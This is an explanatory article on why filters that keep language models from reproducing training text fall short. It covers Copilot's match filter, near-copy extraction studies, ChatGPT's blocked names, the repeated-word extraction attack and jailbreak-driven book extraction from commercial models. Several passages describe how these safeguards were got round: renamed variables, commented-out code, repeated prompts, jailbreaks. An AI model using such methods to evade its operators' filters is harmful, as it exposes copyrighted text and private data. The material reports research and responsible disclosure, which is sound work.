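In February 2026, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced the arrangement for the cloud agent, then called the coding agent. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents lists the gaps for the command-line agent and Spark as limitations. Blocking is awkward for agents because losing a passage may leave them with a broken program, whereas a programmer just keeps typing when Copilot hides a suggestion in the editor.

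Even so, these exceptions are important because agents often create new files, and in 2021 Copilot recited most in nearly empty files. The models are different now, so the old rate may not apply, but a company that chose Block to keep copied code out of its products can no longer rely on that setting alone.

### Does the indemnity depend on the filter?

GitHub promises to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, but this indemnity depends on the filter. In an earlier guide for businesses, GitHub limited the indemnity to unmodified suggestions, and to customers on the Business and Enterprise plans who had set the filter to Block. Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* set the same filter condition for customers who bought Copilot through Microsoft.

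When code referencing became generally available, GitHub extended the indemnity to Business and Enterprise customers who allow matches, provided they comply with the licenses Copilot cites. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* now requires customers either to set the filter to Block or, if they use labels, to comply with the cited licenses. GitHub's *Customer Terms* place licenses bought directly from GitHub since March 5, 2026 under a new agreement that covers all its generative AI services.

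The two routes work better for the editor than for agents. A customer can set the filter to Block and still receive matching code from the cloud agent, with a license cited in the session log. Microsoft's wording of the condition leaves unclear whether the setting is enough in that case, so it is safer to read the log and follow the license. Spark provides no citation, so the customer would have to find the source without Copilot's help.

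## How much rewording gets past an exact-match filter?

Very little rewording is enough. Here is the first sentence of the Gettysburg Address with every tenth word changed:

> Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought about on this continent, a new nation, conceived in Liberty, yet dedicated to the proposition that all men are created alike.

Twenty-seven of the thirty words are Lincoln's, but no more than nine of them appear in a row, so a filter that looks for ten-word matches finds nothing. In general, changing every nth word gets past a filter for n-word runs and leaves a fraction 1 − 1/n of the words unchanged. That is 80% of the text at n = 5 and 98% at n = 50.

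The 150-character limit in Copilot's filter is about 25 English words, so changing one word in 25 would be enough to get prose past it. Code is even easier to reword because renaming one variable changes many places at once. If a function uses a variable called `total` once every 60 characters, renaming it makes every unchanged run shorter than 60 characters, though about 92% of the characters stay the same and the program behaves exactly as before.

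### What got past the filter in 2022

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot with its match filter switched on. When they typed the start of the Quake III square-root function in its usual form, Copilot did not complete it. When they gave the variables French names, Copilot wrote the rest of the function with French names too. When they put a comment mark at the start of each line, Copilot produced the whole original function as comments, presumably because the extra marks broke up the match. They got similar results with a standard sorting routine.

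The user only has to alter the opening, because a capable model continues the alteration through the rest of the passage. The researchers tested whether this also worked for ordinary English by giving GPT-3 and PaLM the first 100 words of well-known texts, either unchanged or with different spacing or capitals. For each model, they compared the next 50 words it generated with the real continuation.

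They needed a score for near-copies and chose BLEU, which researchers devised to grade machine translation. BLEU starts with the share of words in the new text that also occur in the original ($p_1$), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the results:

$$\text{BLEU} = (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

BLEU applies a penalty if the new text is shorter than the original. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.75 as a near-copy. If every tenth word of a long passage is changed, the four shares are about 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which gives a BLEU score of 0.74. A whole page altered like the Lincoln example would therefore fall just below the threshold, so the threshold is fairly strict.

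The table shows how many texts two versions of GPT-3 continued closely enough to count.

| Texts and model | Unchanged | Lower case | Double spaces | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 open-source licenses, original GPT-3 | 23 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| 42 open-source licenses, second version | 30 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| 100 famous speeches, original GPT-3 | 20 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 famous speeches, second version | 12 | 11 | 6 | 3 |

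The second version handled altered text much better, even though it had memorized fewer of the speeches. Neither model had a match filter, so the experiment shows what such a filter would have had to catch. A filter can easily handle these alterations by ignoring capitals and spacing, as BloomScrub does, but translated variable names are harder.

### Near-copies that nobody asked for

Memorized text can get past the filter even when nobody is trying to beat it. Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot undisguised passages that occur very often in public text, and its continuations sometimes passed the filter because they contained mistakes. In the GNU General Public License, for example, Copilot garbled a word and changed some capitals. Elsewhere it changed the whitespace, which should have made no difference, because GitHub said that the filter ignored whitespace. The researchers suspected that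 Copilot had replaced tabs with spaces.

They had chosen passages that Copilot was likely to have memorized, so we can't infer from this how often it happens in normal work. But a programmer who pastes the beginning of a common license into a new file does much the same thing without trying to extract anything.

MemFree, which blocks any token that would complete a known n-gram, produces near-copies because the next most probable token is often a variant of the blocked one. For example, "claim" became "claims", and "Wildlife" became the misspelling "Wildife". After the filter blocked "said" and "replied", the model produced "answered". In another case, the filter changed part of a web link but still let through the email address inside it.

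MemFree removed nearly all the verbatim copies from GPT-Neo's output. It also made the output less similar to the original wherever the unfiltered output would have been a close copy, but average BLEU scores stayed near 0.6 for every model size. Some outputs still scored above 0.9, most of them repetitive text or lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, the filter raised the similarity score by more than 0.1. Zhang and colleagues later found the same weakness with news articles, where MemFree barely increased the number of edits needed to turn the output into the original.

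Ordinary requests can also produce copied text in pieces too short to trigger a filter that requires one long match. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers to everyday prompts with text on the web. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of an answer matched existing text, often because the model had combined snippets from several sources.

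### How many copies does exact matching miss?

Ippolito and colleagues repeated an earlier memorization test, counting near-copies as well as exact ones, and found more memorization, up to twice as much in the worst case. They warned that their similarity threshold of 0.75, which they chose by reading examples, could miss some copies and include outputs that a person might not regard as copies.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) made a more precise estimate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They used Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The simpler Hamming distance compares texts position by position, so a single inserted word can make everything after it count as different. The researchers gave models 50 tokens of a training passage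 and counted a 50-token continuation as a near-copy if it was within five edits of the original.

A model may produce any of a huge number of near-copies of a passage, so the relevant figure is their total probability. Estimating a small total by running the model repeatedly can take around 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead used a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. They then added up the probabilities of all the final continuations within five edits of the passage. This takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts. The search may discard some near-copies, so the sum is a lower bound on the true total.

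For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text but at least a 72% chance of producing it within five edits. Across the whole book, a passage counted as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. With Llama 2 70B, 4,324 passages qualified, 1,606 of them only when near-copies were included. For 80% of those 1,606, the model could not produce the exact text under the test's sampling settings. The near-copies typically differed from the original in trivial ways, such as a space after a dash. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 passages that qualified through near-copies alone, so exact matching misses more as models grow.

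The pattern holds for Wikipedia articles as well as famous novels. For articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the extraction rate was 1.42% for exact copies and 2.57% with near-copies included.

A filter that looks for all 50 tokens would miss all of these near-copies. A filter that looks for shorter sequences would catch many of them, because a passage with one changed token still contains an unchanged run of at least 25. Five evenly spread substitutions can reduce the longest run to eight. The filter's response to a match matters at least as much as the length it looks for. Blocking the answer stops the near-copy, but replacing one token, as MemFree does, may produce another near-copy.

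### Can a filter allow for small changes?

The natural reply is to make the matching fuzzy, so that the filter tolerates differences. Ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation is cheap and causes few extra false alarms. Beyond that, the filter needs a measure of difference such as edit distance, which software computes by filling in a table. If $D_{i,j}$ is the distance between the first $i$ tokens of one text and the first $j$ tokens of the other, then

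$$D_{i,j} = \min\left(D_{i-1,j}+1,\; D_{i,j-1}+1,\; D_{i-1,j-1}+c\right)$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two latest tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. For two passages of 50 tokens the table has about 2,500 entries, which takes a computer almost no time.

Near-copies are hard to catch because it is hard to know which passage to compare them with. A Bloom filter can only look up exact strings, and storing every near-copy is impractical. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. A Bloom filter holding all the variants of that one passage would take about 1.5 terabytes at a 1% error rate.

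Plagiarism checkers avoid this problem by comparing short pieces of text. One method, MinHash, turns every run of, say, five words into a number and keeps only the smallest numbers for each text. The fraction of these numbers that two texts share is a good estimate of how much the texts overlap. Changing every tenth word still leaves half the five-word runs intact, while unrelated texts share almost none. MinHash would therefore easily find a long passage altered like the Lincoln sentence. It needs more storage than a Bloom filter, and the operator has to decide how much overlap is too much.

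Code plagiarism checkers such as JPlag discard layout, comments and variable names, then search what remains for shared sequences. Renaming variables, into French for example, therefore makes no difference. But if Copilot returned a function as comments, the checker would presumably discard it and miss the match.

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how well code-similarity checks detect AI rewriting. They asked coding agents to rewrite open-source Python projects, with the original code available throughout. In one project, the median JPlag similarity was 64%, a clear match, when the agents were told to rename things and keep the same files. It was 22% when they were told to redesign the program from the ground up.

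The researchers then collected 54 ground-up rewrites of six projects, and the median score fell to 12.6%. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own originals. No threshold could catch those 22 without also catching unrelated programs. Scores also varied widely between attempts. When one agent rewrote the same project three times under the same instruction, the rewrites scored 48%, 2% and 39%.

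These agents worked from source code, not from memory, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often models reproduce memorized code in altered form, but it does show what a code checker can recognize. Moumoula and colleagues also looked for traces that might survive a redesign, such as distinctive constants and the names of outside functions. The rewrites kept 44.5% of these on average, but programs that one of the researchers had written independently for the same tasks contained 49.7%. A filter that relied on such traces would therefore block independent work about as readily as copied work. There was only one independent program per project, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the problem is hard to avoid because programs that do the same job need many of the same parts.

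### Matching meaning instead of words

Paraphrasing causes similar trouble in prose. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports a test of two commercial plagiarism checkers, Turnitin and PlagScan, on text rewritten by automatic tools. For Wikipedia articles, Turnitin matched almost 100% of the unaltered text, but an average of 31% to 74% of the rewritten text, depending on the rewriting tool. PlagScan averaged only 1% to 3% in some of the tests. Both checkers did better with longer passages.

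A filter can try to compare meanings with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter flags two texts as a match if the similarity of their lists exceeds a cutoff. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of paraphrased instructions for image-analysis models, searched for the best cutoff on human-labeled examples. At the chosen cutoff, this method found about 85% of the real paraphrases, but a third of the pairs it flagged were not paraphrases.

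The operator can raise the cutoff to reduce false alarms. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained models on five out-of-copyright novels and set a cutoff that wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of passages from unrelated books. Because copies are rare, even that rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If one answer in 1,000 is a near-copy and the filter catches them all, 100,000 answers will produce 100 correct flags and up to about 400 false ones.

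This cutoff also fell far short of catching them all. The researchers asked the models to describe events in the novels. With no protection in place, the embedding check flagged 5% of one model's answers. Three human raters read a sample of 50 answers, and at least two of them judged that 48% reproduced distinctive content beyond a summary. Accurate answers to questions about the books were bound to resemble them, and the raters' judgment is not a legal finding, but the gap is far too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

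### The same story in different words

A model can also copy a book's plot and characters without copying its sentences. Copyright law has long covered this kind of copying. A US court explained in 1930 that if protection were limited to the literal text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CopyBench*, measured this kind of copying with 118 copyrighted novels. They gave a model the opening of a story based on an event in one of the novels and asked it to write an original story. They checked the result for about 20 events from the novel and for its characters' names, leaving out any names in the prompt. A story counted as copying the plot if it contained more than five of the events, and as copying characters if it contained more than three of the names. For literal copying, they used passages from 16 books and looked for near-exact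 continuations.

The table gives the share of outputs from Llama 3 70B that counted as copies.

| Protection | Near-exact text | Plot | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Instruction not to copy | 11.0% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Developer's further training | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

MemFree removed almost all the literal copying but had no real effect on other kinds of copying. The last row shows the version that Meta trained further to follow instructions, which changes the weights. That version copied much less of everything, but its score on factual questions about the books fell from 40 to 30, while MemFree left the score at 40. But in Mixtral, another model, this kind of training reduced literal copying and increased plot copying from 1.3% to 2.0%.

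The rate of literal copying is also a poor guide to how often a model copies plots and characters. GPT-4 Turbo produced fewer near-exact passages than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4% against 2.0%) but copied plots and characters more often, so a developer who tested only for matching text would have concluded that copying was going away.

Turning the test into a filter would be difficult. Character names are easy to find, but a filter that blocked them would also block book reviews. Events are harder to find, and when people checked the events the software had marked as present in a story, they agreed with only 68% of them. *ISACL* (2025), which tried to predict copying from a model's internal state, likewise found paraphrased copying harder to detect than literal copying.

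The strongest protection against paraphrase in Alshehyari and colleagues' test also used the model's internal state. A small classifier read that state before the model began to answer and substituted a refusal if it predicted copying. Human raters judged only 8% of the outputs to be risky, down from 48%. But the classifier also blocked 84% of the questions about events in the novels and 16% of simple factual questions, such as who a character was. In effect, it had learned to recognize the books as a topic. Blocking that many questions might be acceptable for a few books, but hardly for everything in a training set.

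Another approach avoids matching altogether. *Anchored Decoding*, which uses a safe model to steer a risky one, combines their next-token probabilities ($p_s$ and $p_r$):

$$p^* \propto p_s^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\; p_r^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

A larger $\lambda$ moves the result closer to the safe model. At each step, the software sets $\lambda$ to keep the difference between the combined probabilities and the safe model's within a fixed budget, and it carries any unused budget forward. If the prompt is much more predictable to the risky model than to the safe one, as the opening of a famous novel would be, the answer starts with a smaller budget. The method doesn't use a list of forbidden strings, so changing a few words doesn't get around it.

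On passages from 16 copyrighted novels, this method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, with little loss of fluency or accuracy. With Llama 3.1 70B, generation took about 1.1 times as long as normal. The copying score averaged six measures of shared wording, four of which allow for near-copies. It therefore doesn't show whether the method would stop a model from retelling the plot.

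## How well do output filters hold in deployed chatbots?

Researchers can inspect a filter they built themselves, such as MemFree, but the filters in ChatGPT, Gemini and other commercial chatbots are hidden. Outsiders learn about them mainly when they block too much or too little. The companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so when a chatbot withholds a text, it can be hard to tell whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

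### Names that ended the conversation

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer" and instead displayed an error message and ended the chat. Users and reporters soon found five more names that caused the same error: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, American law professors; David Faber, a television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter, in effect a short blocklist, that stopped the answer before it reached the user.

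The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other software uses to send requests to the company's models. The block was therefore part of the ChatGPT app, and the weights could presumably still produce text about all six people. A test in 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* also suggests that the app checked the output. A user typed a blocked name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left, so only the answer would contain the name, and the chat still ended.

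The list probably began with Hood. In early 2023 ChatGPT named him among the people found guilty in a bribery case at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged (Fortune, 2023). Hood told The Courier that the chatbot mixed correct names and dates with an invented 30-month jail term. He said that after he threatened to sue, OpenAI corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when asked about his past. Wilding also reports in *Test case tanks* that GPT-4 stopped giving the false account.

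Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Hood said he dropped the case because a trial would have cost too much. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported that Hood's lawyer had confirmed a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the incorrect content. Ars Technica dates the agreement to April 2023 and says the first name filter may have appeared then.

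In a similar case, ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against Turley, set on a trip to Alaska that never took place, and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) wrote that the app had returned errors for his name for more than a year and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

Complaints don't clearly explain every name on the list. Scorza had publicly described how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data, but Zittrain said he had not asked for a block, and Faber's reason is unknown. Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, was not on the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called the explanations speculation, though the Ars Technica reporter defended his account in the comments.

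OpenAI confirmed little beyond saying that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name, and it lifted that block by December 3. A spokesperson told Deccan Herald, in *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but would not discuss individual cases. In April 2025, the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) found that ChatGPT still would not answer questions about Turley.

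### What the name filter cost

A blocklist can't distinguish between people who share a name, such as David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student with that name. One David Mayer, a theater historian in Manchester who died in 2023, spent his last years dealing with this kind of mistake because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. His family said the confusion froze his financial transactions and disrupted his travel. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block in ChatGPT.

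Other people could also use the filter to interfere with a conversation. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid a blocked name in faint type in a picture of a math problem. When a user gave ChatGPT the picture, the chat stopped for no visible reason. A website owner might also add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

The filter stopped the app from repeating damaging falsehoods about Hood and Turley without any retraining, and OpenAI could undo its mistake about Mayer within days. But the app also stopped giving true information about Hood and Turley, which is why Turley complained that OpenAI had erased the people instead of the error. In 2023 the *Washington Post* had found Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4, repeating the false story about Turley. A name filter in the ChatGPT app could not have stopped that, because it covered only that product.

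Cleaning the training data would not have been simple, because the model seems to have assembled these stories from true facts and plausible inventions, and there may have been no false passage to delete. A classifier that looked for the specific accusation would have blocked less than a filter on the name, but it would have had to recognize the accusation in any wording.

### An exploit and a vulnerability

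A year before the blocked names came to light, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT* (Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could reveal large amounts of its training text. When the researchers asked it to repeat the word "poem" forever, the model eventually stopped behaving like a chatbot and began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. In one example, it gave a real email address and phone number. In the most productive version of the attack, more than 5% of the output consisted of exact copies at least 50 tokens long.

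OpenAI had not published its training data, so to identify copied text, the researchers downloaded and indexed about ten terabytes of text from the internet and searched it for long strings from ChatGPT's answers. They recovered several megabytes of training text for about $200 and estimated that spending more could yield about a gigabyte.

In standard tests, ChatGPT almost never appeared to reveal memorized text, but with the repeated word it did so about 150 times as often. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had noticed the problem, although over a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week.

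The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and published their findings 90 days later. By then, SecurityWeek reported, the attack no longer worked. Nasr and colleagues argued that patching an exploit differs from fixing the vulnerability behind it. They use the analogy of a website that pastes visitors' input into its database commands. A firewall can reject any input containing "drop table", a command that deletes data, but the website will still run other harmful commands. Here the exploit was the repeated word, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorized training text and could stop behaving like a chatbot, which other prompts might take advantage of.

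This is a strong argument against filters that detect a particular attack, but a weaker one against filters that detect the copied text. The researchers' index was essentially an exact-match filter run after the fact, and OpenAI could have run a similar check, with better data, on answers before users saw them. Such a filter would have caught these copies whatever the prompt, but it would not have removed the memorization or solved the problems of reworded text and missing references.

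### Harry Potter from four commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether newer commercial models would reproduce whole books. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still under US copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave the models only a short piece of each book's opening, so any later text had to come from the model. Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, but Gemini and Grok did not.

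The models often drifted away from the original and back again, so the researchers needed a measure that tolerated small differences without counting chance matches. Their software first finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output. It joins neighboring runs if at most two words separate them, then discards anything shorter than 20 words. Next it joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score, which they call near-verbatim recall, is

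$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

where $m$ is the number of matching words in the blocks that are left and $|B|$ is the number of words in the book. Words in the gaps don't count toward $m$. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
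| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. That model refused to continue after the first chapter, but a more laborious procedure extracted more text, so the refusal doesn't mean it had memorized only one chapter.

This book was an extreme case. Most of the tests extracted 10% or less of a book, and the researchers got nothing from any model for *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books. But Claude reproduced more than 94% of each of three other books: *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers had mostly chosen books that an open-weight model was known to have memorized well, so the results are weak evidence about an average book. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training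 data ended, and extracted nothing.

Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the models. They used different settings for each model, looking for those that produced the most text, and mostly reported a single run. The figures show that extraction was possible, but not that GPT-4.1 was safer than Claude or that Claude had memorized more.

Rewording can't explain why these copies got through, because a block of several thousand near-verbatim words would set off almost any proposed match filter that had the book in its reference collection. Gemini's recitation check interrupted some early attempts, but the researchers found a way around it. For the other models, the results don't show whether a match filter was missing, incomplete or badly applied. The researchers used the companies' APIs, so the consumer apps might have stopped more. As the blocked names showed, an app can have filters that the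 API lacks.

The researchers notified all four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some systems. All four companies have since released newer models, which may protect books better or worse than the ones tested.

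Few people would pirate a novel this way. Ahmed and colleagues repeat an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". But the model might be the only accessible source of a private phone number or an unpublished document.

### Fine-tuning brings the text back

Customers can also change a commercial model through fine-tuning, which OpenAI and Google offer. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains its model a little further on them. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects models' recall of memorized books, using 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1.

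They trained each model to turn a plot summary into a full passage in a given author's style, a task a writing assistant might reasonably do. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, without including the passages themselves.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o mostly wrote its own version of the scene. On average, 7.4% of a book's words appeared in its output in matching runs of at least five words, and no run was longer than 26 words. Many runs that short are common phrases. The researchers tested only GPT-4o this thoroughly because of the cost, but a preliminary experiment with the other two models gave similar results.

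This seems to conflict with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced most of a Harry Potter book without a jailbreak. The results probably differ because the requests did. Ahmed and colleagues asked the model to continue a specific book, while Liu and colleagues asked for a new passage based on a summary, and a model can fail the first kind of test but pass the second.

After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced far more of 51 books by 32 other authors than before, and average coverage rose to 48.5%. The researchers describe the highest results as 85% to 90% of a book, though GPT-4o reached 91.9% for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The longest continuous copied passage exceeded 460 words. The models can't have learned these passages from Murakami's novels, so they must have memorized them before fine-tuning.

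Cooper criticized these figures for counting matches of only five words. The count also pools 100 outputs for every passage, so no single answer contained most of a book. The researchers' breakdown by length shows how much this matters. The last column multiplies their shares by the average coverage.

| Length of matching run | Share of matched words | Approximate share of the average book |
|---|---|---|
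| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 37% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 3% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 3% |

Cooper's objection is therefore a good one for the average book, where only about 3% of the text appeared in runs long enough to be clear evidence of memorization. But it doesn't refute the finding, because some books came out in much longer runs. Runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*.

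Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results to fine-tuning on Murakami, and so did Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels. But fine-tuning on machine-written stories led to almost no long copies. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text the model has probably seen before reconnects it to what it memorized. That is plausible, but they ran the Woolf and machine-written comparisons on only one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, and machine-written stories also differ from published novels in style.

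A comparison of three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows the effect of alignment more directly. Meta publishes both the base model, from before alignment, and the aligned version. The researchers tested both, then fine-tuned the aligned one on Murakami's work.

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book in matching runs of five words or more |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| Aligned model | 10.5% to 24.5% |
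| Aligned model after fine-tuning | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The base model copied runs of up to 2,680 words. Alignment hid most of this copying, but fine-tuning on a few thousand English passages of Murakami brought much of it back, including text from two French novels. Alignment therefore had not removed the books from the weights, since the Murakami passages could not have restored them.

### What Google's filter still caught

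Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse, but it doesn't disable a filter that the company runs on its own servers. Gemini often returned an empty answer, with a notice from Google's recitation filter that named the book. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to this filter, which suggests that it kept working after fine-tuning had undone the model's training to refuse.

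It didn't catch everything. *Sapiens* was among the books that triggered the filter, yet Gemini's outputs still covered 85% of it, and runs of at least 50 words covered 42%. One reason may be the 100 attempts per passage. If every attempt produced a copy and the filter independently stopped a fraction $q$ of them, the chance that at least one got through would be

$$1 - q^{100}$$

which is 99% if the filter stops 95% of copies and still 63% if it stops 99%. A real filter's decisions aren't independent, because a string comparison always treats identical text the same way. But the outputs vary from one attempt to the next, and some will contain copies too short or too altered to trigger it. A user who wants one passage needs only one success.

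An input filter would also often be wrong about which passage a prompt will lead the model to copy. Among GPT-4o's copied runs of more than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the one summarized in the prompt. One passage of *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. An output filter therefore has to check the response against the whole book.

Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of the books to run its check. They searched for the longest copied passages in two large collections of web text. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, though the figure fell to 13% when they ignored capitals and punctuation. A filter that looked only for exact matches in web pages would miss many of these passages.

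### Weights that anyone can download

None of these filters protects open-weight models such as Llama, because people who download the weights can run them without a filter. Meta can offer one as a separate program, but nobody has to use it.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested 50 books on 17 open-weight models. Their study included the Harry Potter extraction from Llama 3.1 70B. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a short piece of the book's text was enough to get the model to reproduce the rest. The researchers controlled the software, so they could choose how it selected each token, and repeating the procedure gave the same text every time. The commercial models didn't offer this control, and their answers could change between attempts.

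Refusal training stays with the weights after a download, but the experiment with Llama 3.1 405B shows how much of the text a user can recover with fine-tuning. Meta can release a better Llama, but it can't correct or take back the copies people already have. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, and OpenAI could block a troublesome prompt overnight.

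## Does removing text from the training data stop a model from reproducing it?

Cleaning the training data protects a model even when people download it and run it without an output filter. But the web contains many slightly different copies of popular text, and developers look for them with much the same string matching that output filters use, so they can miss some copies.

### Why repeated text comes back

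Each time training reaches a passage, it adjusts the weights to make the passage's tokens a little more probable. One adjustment usually has little effect on the final model, but a thousand in the same direction add up. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition in models with up to 1.5 billion weights. The models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Deleting nine of ten copies could therefore cut a model's output of a passage by about 99.9%. Doubling the number of passes through the dataset roughly tripled the output of training text, however many copies of the text it contained.

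Duplication explains only part of memorization, though. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) calls it a well-established cause and removes duplicates from its main tests to study the memorization that remains.

### How deduplication finds the copies

Deleting identical documents is easy, and most dataset builders do it, but much of the repeated text is inside pages that otherwise differ. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, a collection of web pages, even though its builders had already removed repeated paragraphs.

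They used a suffix array to find exact repeats. The software joins all the documents into one long sequence and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. In "to be or not to be", the two positions where "to be" starts end up next to each other. Copies of a passage in a large dataset are also grouped together, so the software only has to compare neighbors in the sorted list. When the text starting at two neighboring positions matches for at least 50 tokens, the software deletes one copy.

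This misses documents that are identical except for a few names or dates. For those, Lee and colleagues used MinHash, the plagiarism-checking method that turns short runs of text into numbers. They kept 9,000 numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20, and compared two documents more closely if all 20 numbers matched in at least one group. If $s$ is the number of five-token runs the documents share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together, the chance of this is

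$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

That probability is 99.5% at $s = 0.8$, 30% at 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. For a document altered like the Gettysburg Address, with every tenth word changed, $s$ is about 0.33, so the software would almost never detect the copy. Looser settings would catch it but also produce far more pairs to compare.

Lee and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4 and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a copied run of at least 50 tokens.

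| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Kandpal and colleagues used a stricter measure to retest the model trained without exact repeats, and found that it reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as the original.

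Deduplication also saves money. It made the datasets up to 19% smaller, and the models predicted new text at least as well as before. However, it could leave a model with a document's content but not its attribution, because the repeated part of a document is often the part that gives credit, such as a license notice.

These are old results from small models, but the main limitation still applies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that the models trained on deduplicated data memorized less, and suggested that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates. Deduplication also normally leaves one copy of each text, so it isn't enough for someone who wants a text removed entirely.

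### What retraining costs

Retraining a model from scratch without any copy of the text removes it by definition, so researchers use retraining as the standard for judging unlearning, a substitute that takes less compute.

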